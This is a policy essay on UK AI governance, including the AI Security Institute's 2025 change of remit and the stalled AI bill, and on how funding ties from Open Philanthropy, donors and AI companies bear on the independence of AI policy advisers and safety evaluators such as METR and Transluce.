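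Much of the study is about ideas from the safety camp. An appendix examines responsible scaling policies, in which a developer states which dangerous abilities would make it add safeguards or stop. METR, the evaluator that now works inside Anthropic, popularised the term. Some interviewees hoped these policies would make companies compete on safety, while others found them too vague to check. Ada's researchers wanted the government to set its own limits, so that a cautious company would not lose customers to a reckless one. The study cites both Apollo Research's call for a science of evaluations and *Stochastic Parrots*, unlike the great majority of academic papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined.

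### From Safety to Security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute, a few months before its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name. According to the UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

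In his statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), Kyle said the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. He said his department would deal with bias in other ways, including a "fairness innovation challenge".

The claim about priorities does not fit the founding document, in which officials planned to test for biased answers and systemic discrimination. But AISI may have moved away from that plan before its name changed. When Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, reviewed its first year, they still listed effects on society among its tests, but they mentioned the manipulation of whole populations as a concern and did not mention bias.

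Kyle also gave a reason for leaving bias out. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that AISI's staff were scientists rather than politicians, and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". But the founding document had given them a more modest task than that. A tester can report that a model scores the same job application lower under a different name without deciding what the law should do about it. Kyle's reason justifies keeping AISI out of political decisions, but not giving up measurements of bias.

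The announcement did not list loss of control among AISI's subjects either. The Center for AI Policy interpreted the change as limiting AISI to harms with a clear perpetrator, which would exclude a model escaping control by itself. But AISI seems to have kept the subject in practice. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The new remit therefore left room for the main concern of AI safety, although it excluded one of the main concerns of AI ethics.

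In the AI Now Institute's response, its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), focused on AISI's partnership with the defence laboratory rather than on bias. Khlaaf welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the dangers of frontier models in military use, but warned that superficial checks could give those models approval before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluations insulated from industry partnerships.

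This was a real concern, because on the same day Kyle had announced an agreement with Anthropic that covered, among other things, the use of AI in public services. A different government unit negotiated it, but a government that hopes to benefit from a company's models has a reason to be lenient with that company. AISI also relied on companies like Anthropic to voluntarily give it access to their models.

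### The missing bill

Labour had planned to replace some of these voluntary arrangements with law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that a bill would make companies' safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. Ilott and Leung had called a statutory footing critical to giving AISI the power and independence it needed. By late 2026 neither change had become law.

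Some members of Parliament wanted to go much further. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Alex Sobel's proposal to ban superintelligence, and that the government declined.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that British copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He saw no point in passing a bill "for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. Britain's limits also do little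 about models trained abroad, and American and Chinese companies make most of the advanced ones.

On 12 October, Narayan sounded more willing to pass new laws when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in a speech published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Five weeks later, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's rules. They found that AISI still had no guarantee that it would get access to new models before release or that companies would tell it about incidents. Ada had called for measures on at least seven of the ten gaps.

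| Gap identified by MPs in 2026 | What Ada recommended in 2023 or 2024 |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm | Limits set by the government, not by companies |
| No legal right of access to models | Legal duties to give evaluators access |
| No independent check on safety claims | Certification schemes for outside evaluators |
| No evidence of safety before release | Independent audits before companies deploy a system |
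| No compulsory incident reports | Incident reporting alongside evaluations |
| No power to halt deployment | Power to block models that appear unsafe |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Legal liability throughout the supply chain |

Safety campaigners had been asking for similar things, so the MPs did not necessarily get their ideas from Ada. ControlAI, for example, wants AISI to become an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards for frontier models. Ada's *Mission critical* had suggested giving all regulators a common set of powers over AI. Those powers could cover the simple scoring tools that a frontier regulator would ignore.

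In November, human rights groups including Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE asked Burnham for a different kind of bill, with an independent regulator, legal duties for everyone who develops or uses AI, and a ban on AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights. Their ban could apply to software that officials already use, unlike the one Sobel's supporters wanted, which was aimed at a technology that developers have yet to build.

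Narayan had given the government's general position in a written answer to Parliament in April, saying that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. This resembles Ada's argument that harm depends on context, but such regulation works only if someone checks how the systems are used, and Ada's researchers were not confident that anyone did. THINK Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) describes their finding that many organisations still assess themselves and choose what to disclose.

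Burnham made his own position clearer on 30 November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. He told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He hopes for a deal in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. His principles for Britain also include transparency and independent verification. But on 1 December, Khan (2026) pointed out in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Burnham had still not committed to new laws.

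### Who influenced whom

The government's new priorities affected what Ada studied. Ada was known for its work on data and public services, but it spent months examining dangerous capabilities and companies' plans for handling them. Its researchers also continued their older work. Just before the summit they wrote *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023), a guide for officials, and in 2026 they were still studying AI in public bodies. They made much the same demand in both areas, that organisations should not be the only judges of their own AI.

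There is less evidence that Ada changed the government's frontier agenda. Officials named Ada in AISI's founding document, defined safety broadly and planned to test for discrimination, all within two months of Davies and Birtwistle's essay. Vallor, Luger and others had been pressing for similar changes, so Ada cannot take all the credit. The plan to test for discrimination did not last. Fifteen months later, Kyle announced that AISI would not focus on bias.

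Ada and the government also exchanged people and advice. Mahi Hardalupas, who co-wrote *Under the radar?*, had worked on foundation models at the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation before joining Ada, according to the institute. Officials from the technology department commented on drafts of the study. Ada's researchers still criticised the government's reliance on voluntary agreements.

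The Alan Turing Institute had worked with Ada on a survey of public attitudes to AI, and AISI's founders had named the Turing Institute as another source for tests of social effects, so AISI's change of remit in 2025 affected both institutes. GovAI's work on advanced AI, by contrast, fits AISI's remit as well as it did before the change.

Ada has had more visible success in Parliament than with ministers. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a speaker who wanted AI principles put into law quoted Ada's judgement that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The Commons committee's proposals that autumn were close to Ada's, but ministers decide whether to turn them into a government bill.

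## Funding ties and the labels they attract

The Ada Lovelace Institute depends on funding from the Nuffield Foundation, and most other AI policy organisations also depend on grants. Observers use those grants to decide which camp an organisation belongs to, and sometimes whether to trust it. Much of the suspicion concerns Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism, and the evaluators who now work inside AI companies.

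### The Horizon fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a non-profit that places technology experts in government offices and think tanks. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen Horizon fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping Chuck Schumer prepare AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, at RAND and at CSET.

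The arrangement was legal under a federal law that since 1970 has let non-profits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, fund similar fellows. Congress accepts these fellows because it has few technical experts of its own.

Deborah Raji feared that Open Philanthropy's network would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian expected Congress to act on AI once and then lose interest, so whatever it heard about first would matter a great deal. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised the more general objection that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest.

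Open Philanthropy also had ties to the companies. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of its work, invested in Anthropic in 2021, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior officers sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz promised to give any returns to charity, and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the officer had no financial interest in Anthropic.

Levine also said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship had no policy goals and that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

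Open Philanthropy's description of the fellowship, last updated in August 2022, complicates these replies because it mentioned considering candidates who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also promised to value ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. Horizon's later web page omitted the wording about shared interests. The original wording suggests that the programme set out to attract people with certain interests, though someone can be interested in pandemics without having any opinion on AI licences.

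The evidence that the fellows had access is much stronger than the evidence that they changed any law. Photographs show at least two of them at Schumer's first AI forum, and Open Philanthropy expected fellows to help draft legislation. But Young's fellow was working mainly on biotechnology, and the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research funding. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

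Links to Open Philanthropy also do not explain who wanted licences. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such links, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress for licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". Levine argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare small ones, which is true only if the law exempts small developers.

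### The grants to CSET and RAND

Politico also listed Open Philanthropy's grants to other organisations.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | Work on AI safety |
| CSET | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million | |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | |
| Horizon | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | First group of fellows |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million | |
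| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |

CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, which provided almost all its funding, and might not have existed without it. The two grants to RAND total $15.5 million, at most about 5% of its annual revenue, which is well over $300 million and comes mostly from government. But Jason Matheny, RAND's head, could decide how to spend the grants, and $15.5 million is a large sum in a new field. For someone judging RAND's advice on AI, the share of its AI work that the grants paid for matters more than their share of its total revenue.

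On 19 April 2023, in the same month as the first RAND grant, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed proposal for AI licences to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson explained that the proposal was unfinished and said the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations.

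The timing is weak evidence of influence, although it looks bad. A detailed plan takes time to write, so Alstott had probably started before the money arrived, and the foundation may have chosen RAND because people there already held such views. Asking for secrecy is a separate problem, because readers could not take the funding into account while they did not know the proposal existed.

CSET's spokesperson said that it had full control over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised harms that AI was already causing. Matheny's position was harder to defend, because in September 2023 he joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic while running RAND, which advised Congress on rules for companies like Anthropic. RAND called him "financially disinterested", but a trustee can owe loyalty to a company without owning any of it. He left the trust that December,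 and Anthropic said he left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

### Who pays for ethics work

AI ethics and civil-society groups also have large funders. In November 2023, a few weeks after the Politico article, ten foundations including Ford, MacArthur, Packard and the Omidyar Network announced more than $200 million for work on AI, with priorities such as democracy, rights and workers. DAIR had started two years earlier with $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur and others.

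The $200 million is more than the total of all the grants in the table, about $151 million. But Open Philanthropy made many other grants for AI safety, and foundations can count money they already planned to spend, so the comparison doesn't show that the ethics camp is richer. Before the announcement, Raji told Politico that civil rights groups were less organised and had less money than the effective altruists. Both camps depend on a small number of wealthy donors with clear views about which harms matter.

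The donors differ in what they own. A large foundation usually has a varied portfolio, which may include technology shares but depends little on any single AI company. Moskovitz, by contrast, had bought a stake in Anthropic directly. Some organisations concerned with AI's effects on society take money from technology companies. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on fairness and labour as well as safety. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, the Partnership treats its main corporate funding as a charitable gift for general support, which companies cannot reserve for particular projects.

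This prevents a company from buying the findings it wants, but the company can still stop giving after a study it dislikes. Meredith Whittaker made a similar point about academics in 2021, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI evaluation. Researchers who rely on a company's computers or models feel pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access, even if the company never censors them. Ethics researchers developed this criticism largely in response to corporate money, and it applies equally well to the evaluators that AI safety researchers trust.

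### The attack on effective altruism in 2026

In 2023, critics mostly accused effective altruists of serving AI companies, but in 2026 members of the Trump administration accused them of obstructing AI. Nolan and Forlini (2026) describe the campaign in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. In mid-September, the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" that he said was meant to force the military into submission, and his under-secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the ideology dangerous.

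The attacks came as Altman and Dario Amodei were warning publicly about the pace of AI development. Trump rejected an international slowdown. He worried about losing ground to China, and shares in AI companies had been supporting the stock market. Nolan and Forlini interpret the campaign as a way to discredit public concern about AI before that concern led to legislation.

Effective altruism makes an easy political target. It began in 2009 with a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. In a 2024 survey on the movement's own forum, 70% of respondents leaned left, 69% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. Readers can infer little from these figures about a RAND analyst whose salary comes partly from a foundation grant, and nothing about whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon.

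The campaign does not seem to have reassured people about AI. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The worry extends well beyond one small movement, though one poll cannot show whether the attacks increased or reduced it.

A link to effective altruism is therefore a very weak predictor of the policies someone will support. Critics have applied the label both to people they thought would protect AI companies from regulation and to people they thought would regulate them too heavily. Some people worried about the campaign think it could damage the agreement on AI rules that was starting to form across political lines. An ethics researcher who wants audits, for example, might become reluctant to sign a letter alongside people the government has called dangerous, even if she agrees with all of it.

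### Bak-Coleman's criticism of the evaluators

The most detailed recent argument about funding concerns the AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote the September letter on embedded evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, published on 28 November 2026, Joe Bak-Coleman, a scientist who studies collective behaviour, examined the money and careers behind the Forum's twelve member organisations. He found that most belong to a network that grew with the help of money from effective altruists. He made an exception for a few members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which fought to keep discrimination on the EU's list of risks.

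People also move between the organisations. The co-founder of one member, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI, CSET and Longview Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asked how people would react if a charity with ties to Shell and BP funded the evaluators of oil companies.

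He took his test of independence from METR's own policy, under which staff should write down the full details of any potential conflict, then ask whether an outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test depends on how an evaluator looks as well as how it behaves, so an honest evaluator can fail it. That is reasonable when the public cannot check the work itself.

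The analogy with oil is inexact, because a charity with oil money would probably want people to worry less about oil, whereas effective altruists' charities have spent heavily on warning people about AI. A donor who owns part of Anthropic and fears human extinction has reasons to want both a high share price and a harsh safety report. Such a donor is still not neutral. Even if everyone is honest about the risks an evaluator studies, the conflict could draw attention away from present dangers toward distant ones, or lead to more trust in one company than in its rivals.

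*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. Developers had carried out 68% of these evaluations themselves, so the usual alternative to an outside evaluator with awkward donors is a company testing its own model. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different companies' system cards, and some had funding from the developers they were helping to evaluate. The money came from fewer sources than chance would explain, which supports Bak-Coleman's account of a small, connected field.

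### Two evaluators' rules on money

The Forum's members differ in the funding they accept. METR depends mainly on donations, and its rules are stricter than those in Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

| Source of support | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Has not accepted their money | Allows it within limits; received none in 2025 |
| The companies' employees | Refuses donations from staff of frontier companies | 38% of 2025 revenue |
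| Free use of models or computing | Uses a significant amount | May accept it, and promises to disclose it |

METR's rule used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post on a forum for effective altruists, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said it was open to donations from most employees of AI companies, as long as those donations made up less than half its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She also said METR needed so much money because it competes for staff with the companies it evaluates, where salaries have been rising fast.

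An organization that refuses employees' donations can still take investors' money. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor associated with that fund, led Anthropic's 2021 investment round, in which Eric Schmidt also invested. Bak-Coleman complains that the Forum's standard does not require evaluators to disclose such stakes. But METR has many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Losing one donor would hurt METR less than losing Open Philanthropy would have hurt CSET.

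Transluce is more exposed, with 32% of its 2025 revenue coming from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all in donations without conditions. An evaluator that loses a third of its income may have to lay off staff, and its managers know this when they publish. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a critical post on the effective altruists' forum, describes how such dependence can arise without anyone intending it. The movement encouraged people to work on AI safety, some of them joined AI companies and became rich, and they now donate to the organisations that oversee those companies.

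Transluce publishes these percentages, has done no paid evaluations, and refuses money that would give a donor editorial control. Other organisations limit company money instead. FAR.AI, which researches AI safety, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total, according to *We are committed to transparency*. A cap is easy to check, but a cap only on company money would not have affected Transluce, whose money came from employees acting as individuals.

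### The loopholes in AEF-1

After the first essay, people involved in the Forum sent Bak-Coleman its standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. He answered on 3 December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which compares the standard with the conflict-of-interest rules that scientific and medical journals use. In an example he invented to show the standard's weaknesses, Andy and his sister Ann start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and founds an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

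| Situation | AEF-1, as Bak-Coleman quotes it | A rule from another field |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator left the company last year | The checklist covers only current employment | The journal PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months |
| An evaluator is discussing a job with the company | The checklist covers only current employment | |
| A competitor owns part of the evaluator | Evaluators must disclose the stake, but there is no express ban on control by a competitor | US heart associations let panel members with ties to a competing product discuss a recommendation but not vote on it |

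Bak-Coleman found cases of each. One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the October assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, because the evaluator did not work there yet. A former OpenAI employee contributed to METR's report on frontier risks, which covered OpenAI, but was not listed on its checklist. A co-author of Transluce's mental health evaluation had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its document on GPT-4o, one of the models the evaluation tested.

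His criticism is strongest on recent employment. Consultants and former staff keep friends, habits of thought and sometimes shares long after they leave. Adding a question about the previous four years would take evaluators almost no effort.

The example of Andy and Ann makes the standard look weaker than it is. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts clearly, which would cover Andy's job offer even though the checklist does not mention it. Each evaluator must also publish and follow a conflict policy. METR's policy is broad enough to cover job talks, and Bak-Coleman learned of the Anthropic case from the disclosures in METR's own report. But the standard still relies on the evaluator's conscience, because someone who wanted to hide a job offer could answer every item on the checklist truthfully without mentioning it.

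Bak-Coleman's example of a tie to a competitor is Goodfire, one of the four assessors OpenAI chose. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, though Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over it. An evaluator with a rival's money might be too harsh on the company it assesses, whereas the usual worry is that it will be too kind. It might also learn things that the rival would like to know. The donations to Transluce raise a milder version of this problem, since it is assessing OpenAI after receiving about five times as much from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's.

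The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter is stricter than AEF-1 on ownership, because its condition covers any frontier company and so excludes control by a competitor. A minority investment without control might still be acceptable under both.

Not everyone thinks these ties make the evaluators unsuitable. Mowshowitz criticized the access OpenAI granted but called its four assessors credible partners and good choices. Someone who knows the field well may judge the evaluators' competence better than an outsider, but is also more likely to know them personally.

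### From money to belief

People who cite a grant usually want to show something about the recipient's beliefs. The recipient may have already agreed with the funder. The grant may have changed what the recipient studies or thinks, or it may have changed neither. The list of donors on a website can be the same in each case.

Suppose a foundation concerned about catastrophic risk funds 40 of the 200 researchers who apply. Two years later, 30 of the 40 grantees (75%) put catastrophic risk first, compared with 48 of the 160 rejected applicants (30%). A critic might attribute the difference to the money, but that depends on what the grantees believed when they applied. If the same 30 already put catastrophic risk first, the foundation chose people who agreed with it. If only 12 of the 40 did (also 30%), and the rejected group did not change, then something about the grant probably persuaded the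 other 18.

Telling these cases apart would require knowing what the applicants thought beforehand. Comparing people who narrowly won grants with people who narrowly missed them would help even more, since the two groups should have been similar at the start. Foundations hold the scores and applications needed for such a study and could share them with a researcher they do not fund, if the applicants agreed.

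Researchers' topics and beliefs also need to be measured separately. A biologist with a biosecurity grant may spend every working day on screening DNA orders and still think that discrimination is the greater injustice. A list of her papers would show that the grant had changed what she studies, but only an interview or a survey could show whether her beliefs had changed as a result.

For evaluators, the main concern is whether funding changes their findings. Two teams with different donors could test this by examining the same evidence and writing down their conclusions before seeing each other's. Enough of these assessments would show whether evaluators who receive money from a company's employees are consistently gentler towards that company. Researchers could also compare METR's reports from before and after it changed its policy on employees' donations, although AI models and METR's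 access to them have changed a great deal in the meantime.

The evidence so far is patchy. Horizon's early description of its fellowship points to selection, while RAND's biosecurity grant points to a change in what people study, since it was meant to pay for more work on that subject. Recipients do not always say what a suspicious reader would expect: one CSET researcher defended state AI laws, and METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a warning threshold. But a careful evaluator that wanted to look independent would also disagree occasionally, so a long record is much stronger evidence than one example.

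Ada is a useful comparison because it started working on frontier AI while its main funder stayed the same. Someone who knew only who funded Ada would probably not have guessed that it would study model evaluations.

Critics of Open Philanthropy can argue that its funding skews what Congress hears without changing anyone's mind. If one foundation pays for twelve congressional advisers who care about pandemics and loss of control, and nobody pays for twelve who care about discrimination, Congress will hear far more about the first set of harms even if every adviser is honest. This is the strongest argument against the Horizon fellowship, and Zwetsloot's assurance that Horizon does not screen for beliefs only partly answers it, because people also choose which fellowships to apply for.

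The obvious remedy for that imbalance is to add advisers with other interests, and the foundations' $200 million could pay for some. Removing the existing fellows would make Congress more dependent on lobbyists for technical advice without bringing in anyone from the ethics camp.

### Disclosure, recusal and their limits

Disclosure is most useful when the problem is secrecy. In 2023 Venkatasubramanian complained that lawmakers might not know about the conflicts of interest behind the advice they received. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. Horizon already listed the fellows' names and previous jobs on its website, but a busy senator would not necessarily know who funded Horizon, what that funder wanted, or which companies the funder's donors had invested in.

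Readers who know about a conflict still have to decide how much to discount the findings. That is manageable if the data are public, because anyone can repeat the analysis. It is much harder with embedded evaluations, because readers cannot look at the evidence to see whether the conflict mattered. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the October assessment had several plausible interpretations. When evidence is ambiguous, the result depends on the evaluator's judgement, and a hope of future employment could do the most damage there.

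Recusal removes a personal conflict more completely. The person discussing a job with Anthropic could have stepped aside from the assessment until the talks ended. But METR has six people at Anthropic, so each recusal would remove a sixth of the team. Gyges argues that all of METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to follow the rules for financial auditors, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

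Recusal also does nothing about an organisation's need for access, which gives evaluators a reason to want to be invited back. Anthropic has published a test of independence, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Read strictly, the condition about operational dependence would disqualify nearly everyone who works inside an AI company, because they can study its unreleased models only for as long as the company lets them.

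Adan and colleagues treat this dependence as a separate part of independence. They argue that evaluators need to be able to reach and publish their own conclusions, run and repeat tests, and keep working over time. They rated twelve African evaluation projects and found that researchers who designed a test without controlling the resources it ran on never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the ratings are their own. The result still helps explain why refusing company money is not enough by itself to make METR independent, because companies supply the models and much of the free computing it uses.

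Their scoring treats a foundation grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the foundation normally cannot take it back during the funded period. It treats free credits from a company as only partly under the evaluator's control. Bak-Coleman, by contrast, worries about the foundations themselves. Both views can be right at different times, because a three-year grant protects an evaluator from its funder in the first year but much less in the third, when the evaluator is writing its next application.

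Other proposals would break the link between a company and the evaluator it pays or chooses. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a pooled fund that the industry would pay for. Many assessors are so small that their survival can depend on a contract with one company, and with a pool, no single company could punish a critical report by ending its payments. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now select their own outside assessors.

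A pooled fund or a clearinghouse would weaken the pressure to please a particular company, although former colleagues would still be assessing one another. A committee would have to divide the money between tests for weapons risks and tests for discrimination, whereas today wealthy donors and the companies make most of those decisions. Both camps would have good reason to care who sat on the committee.
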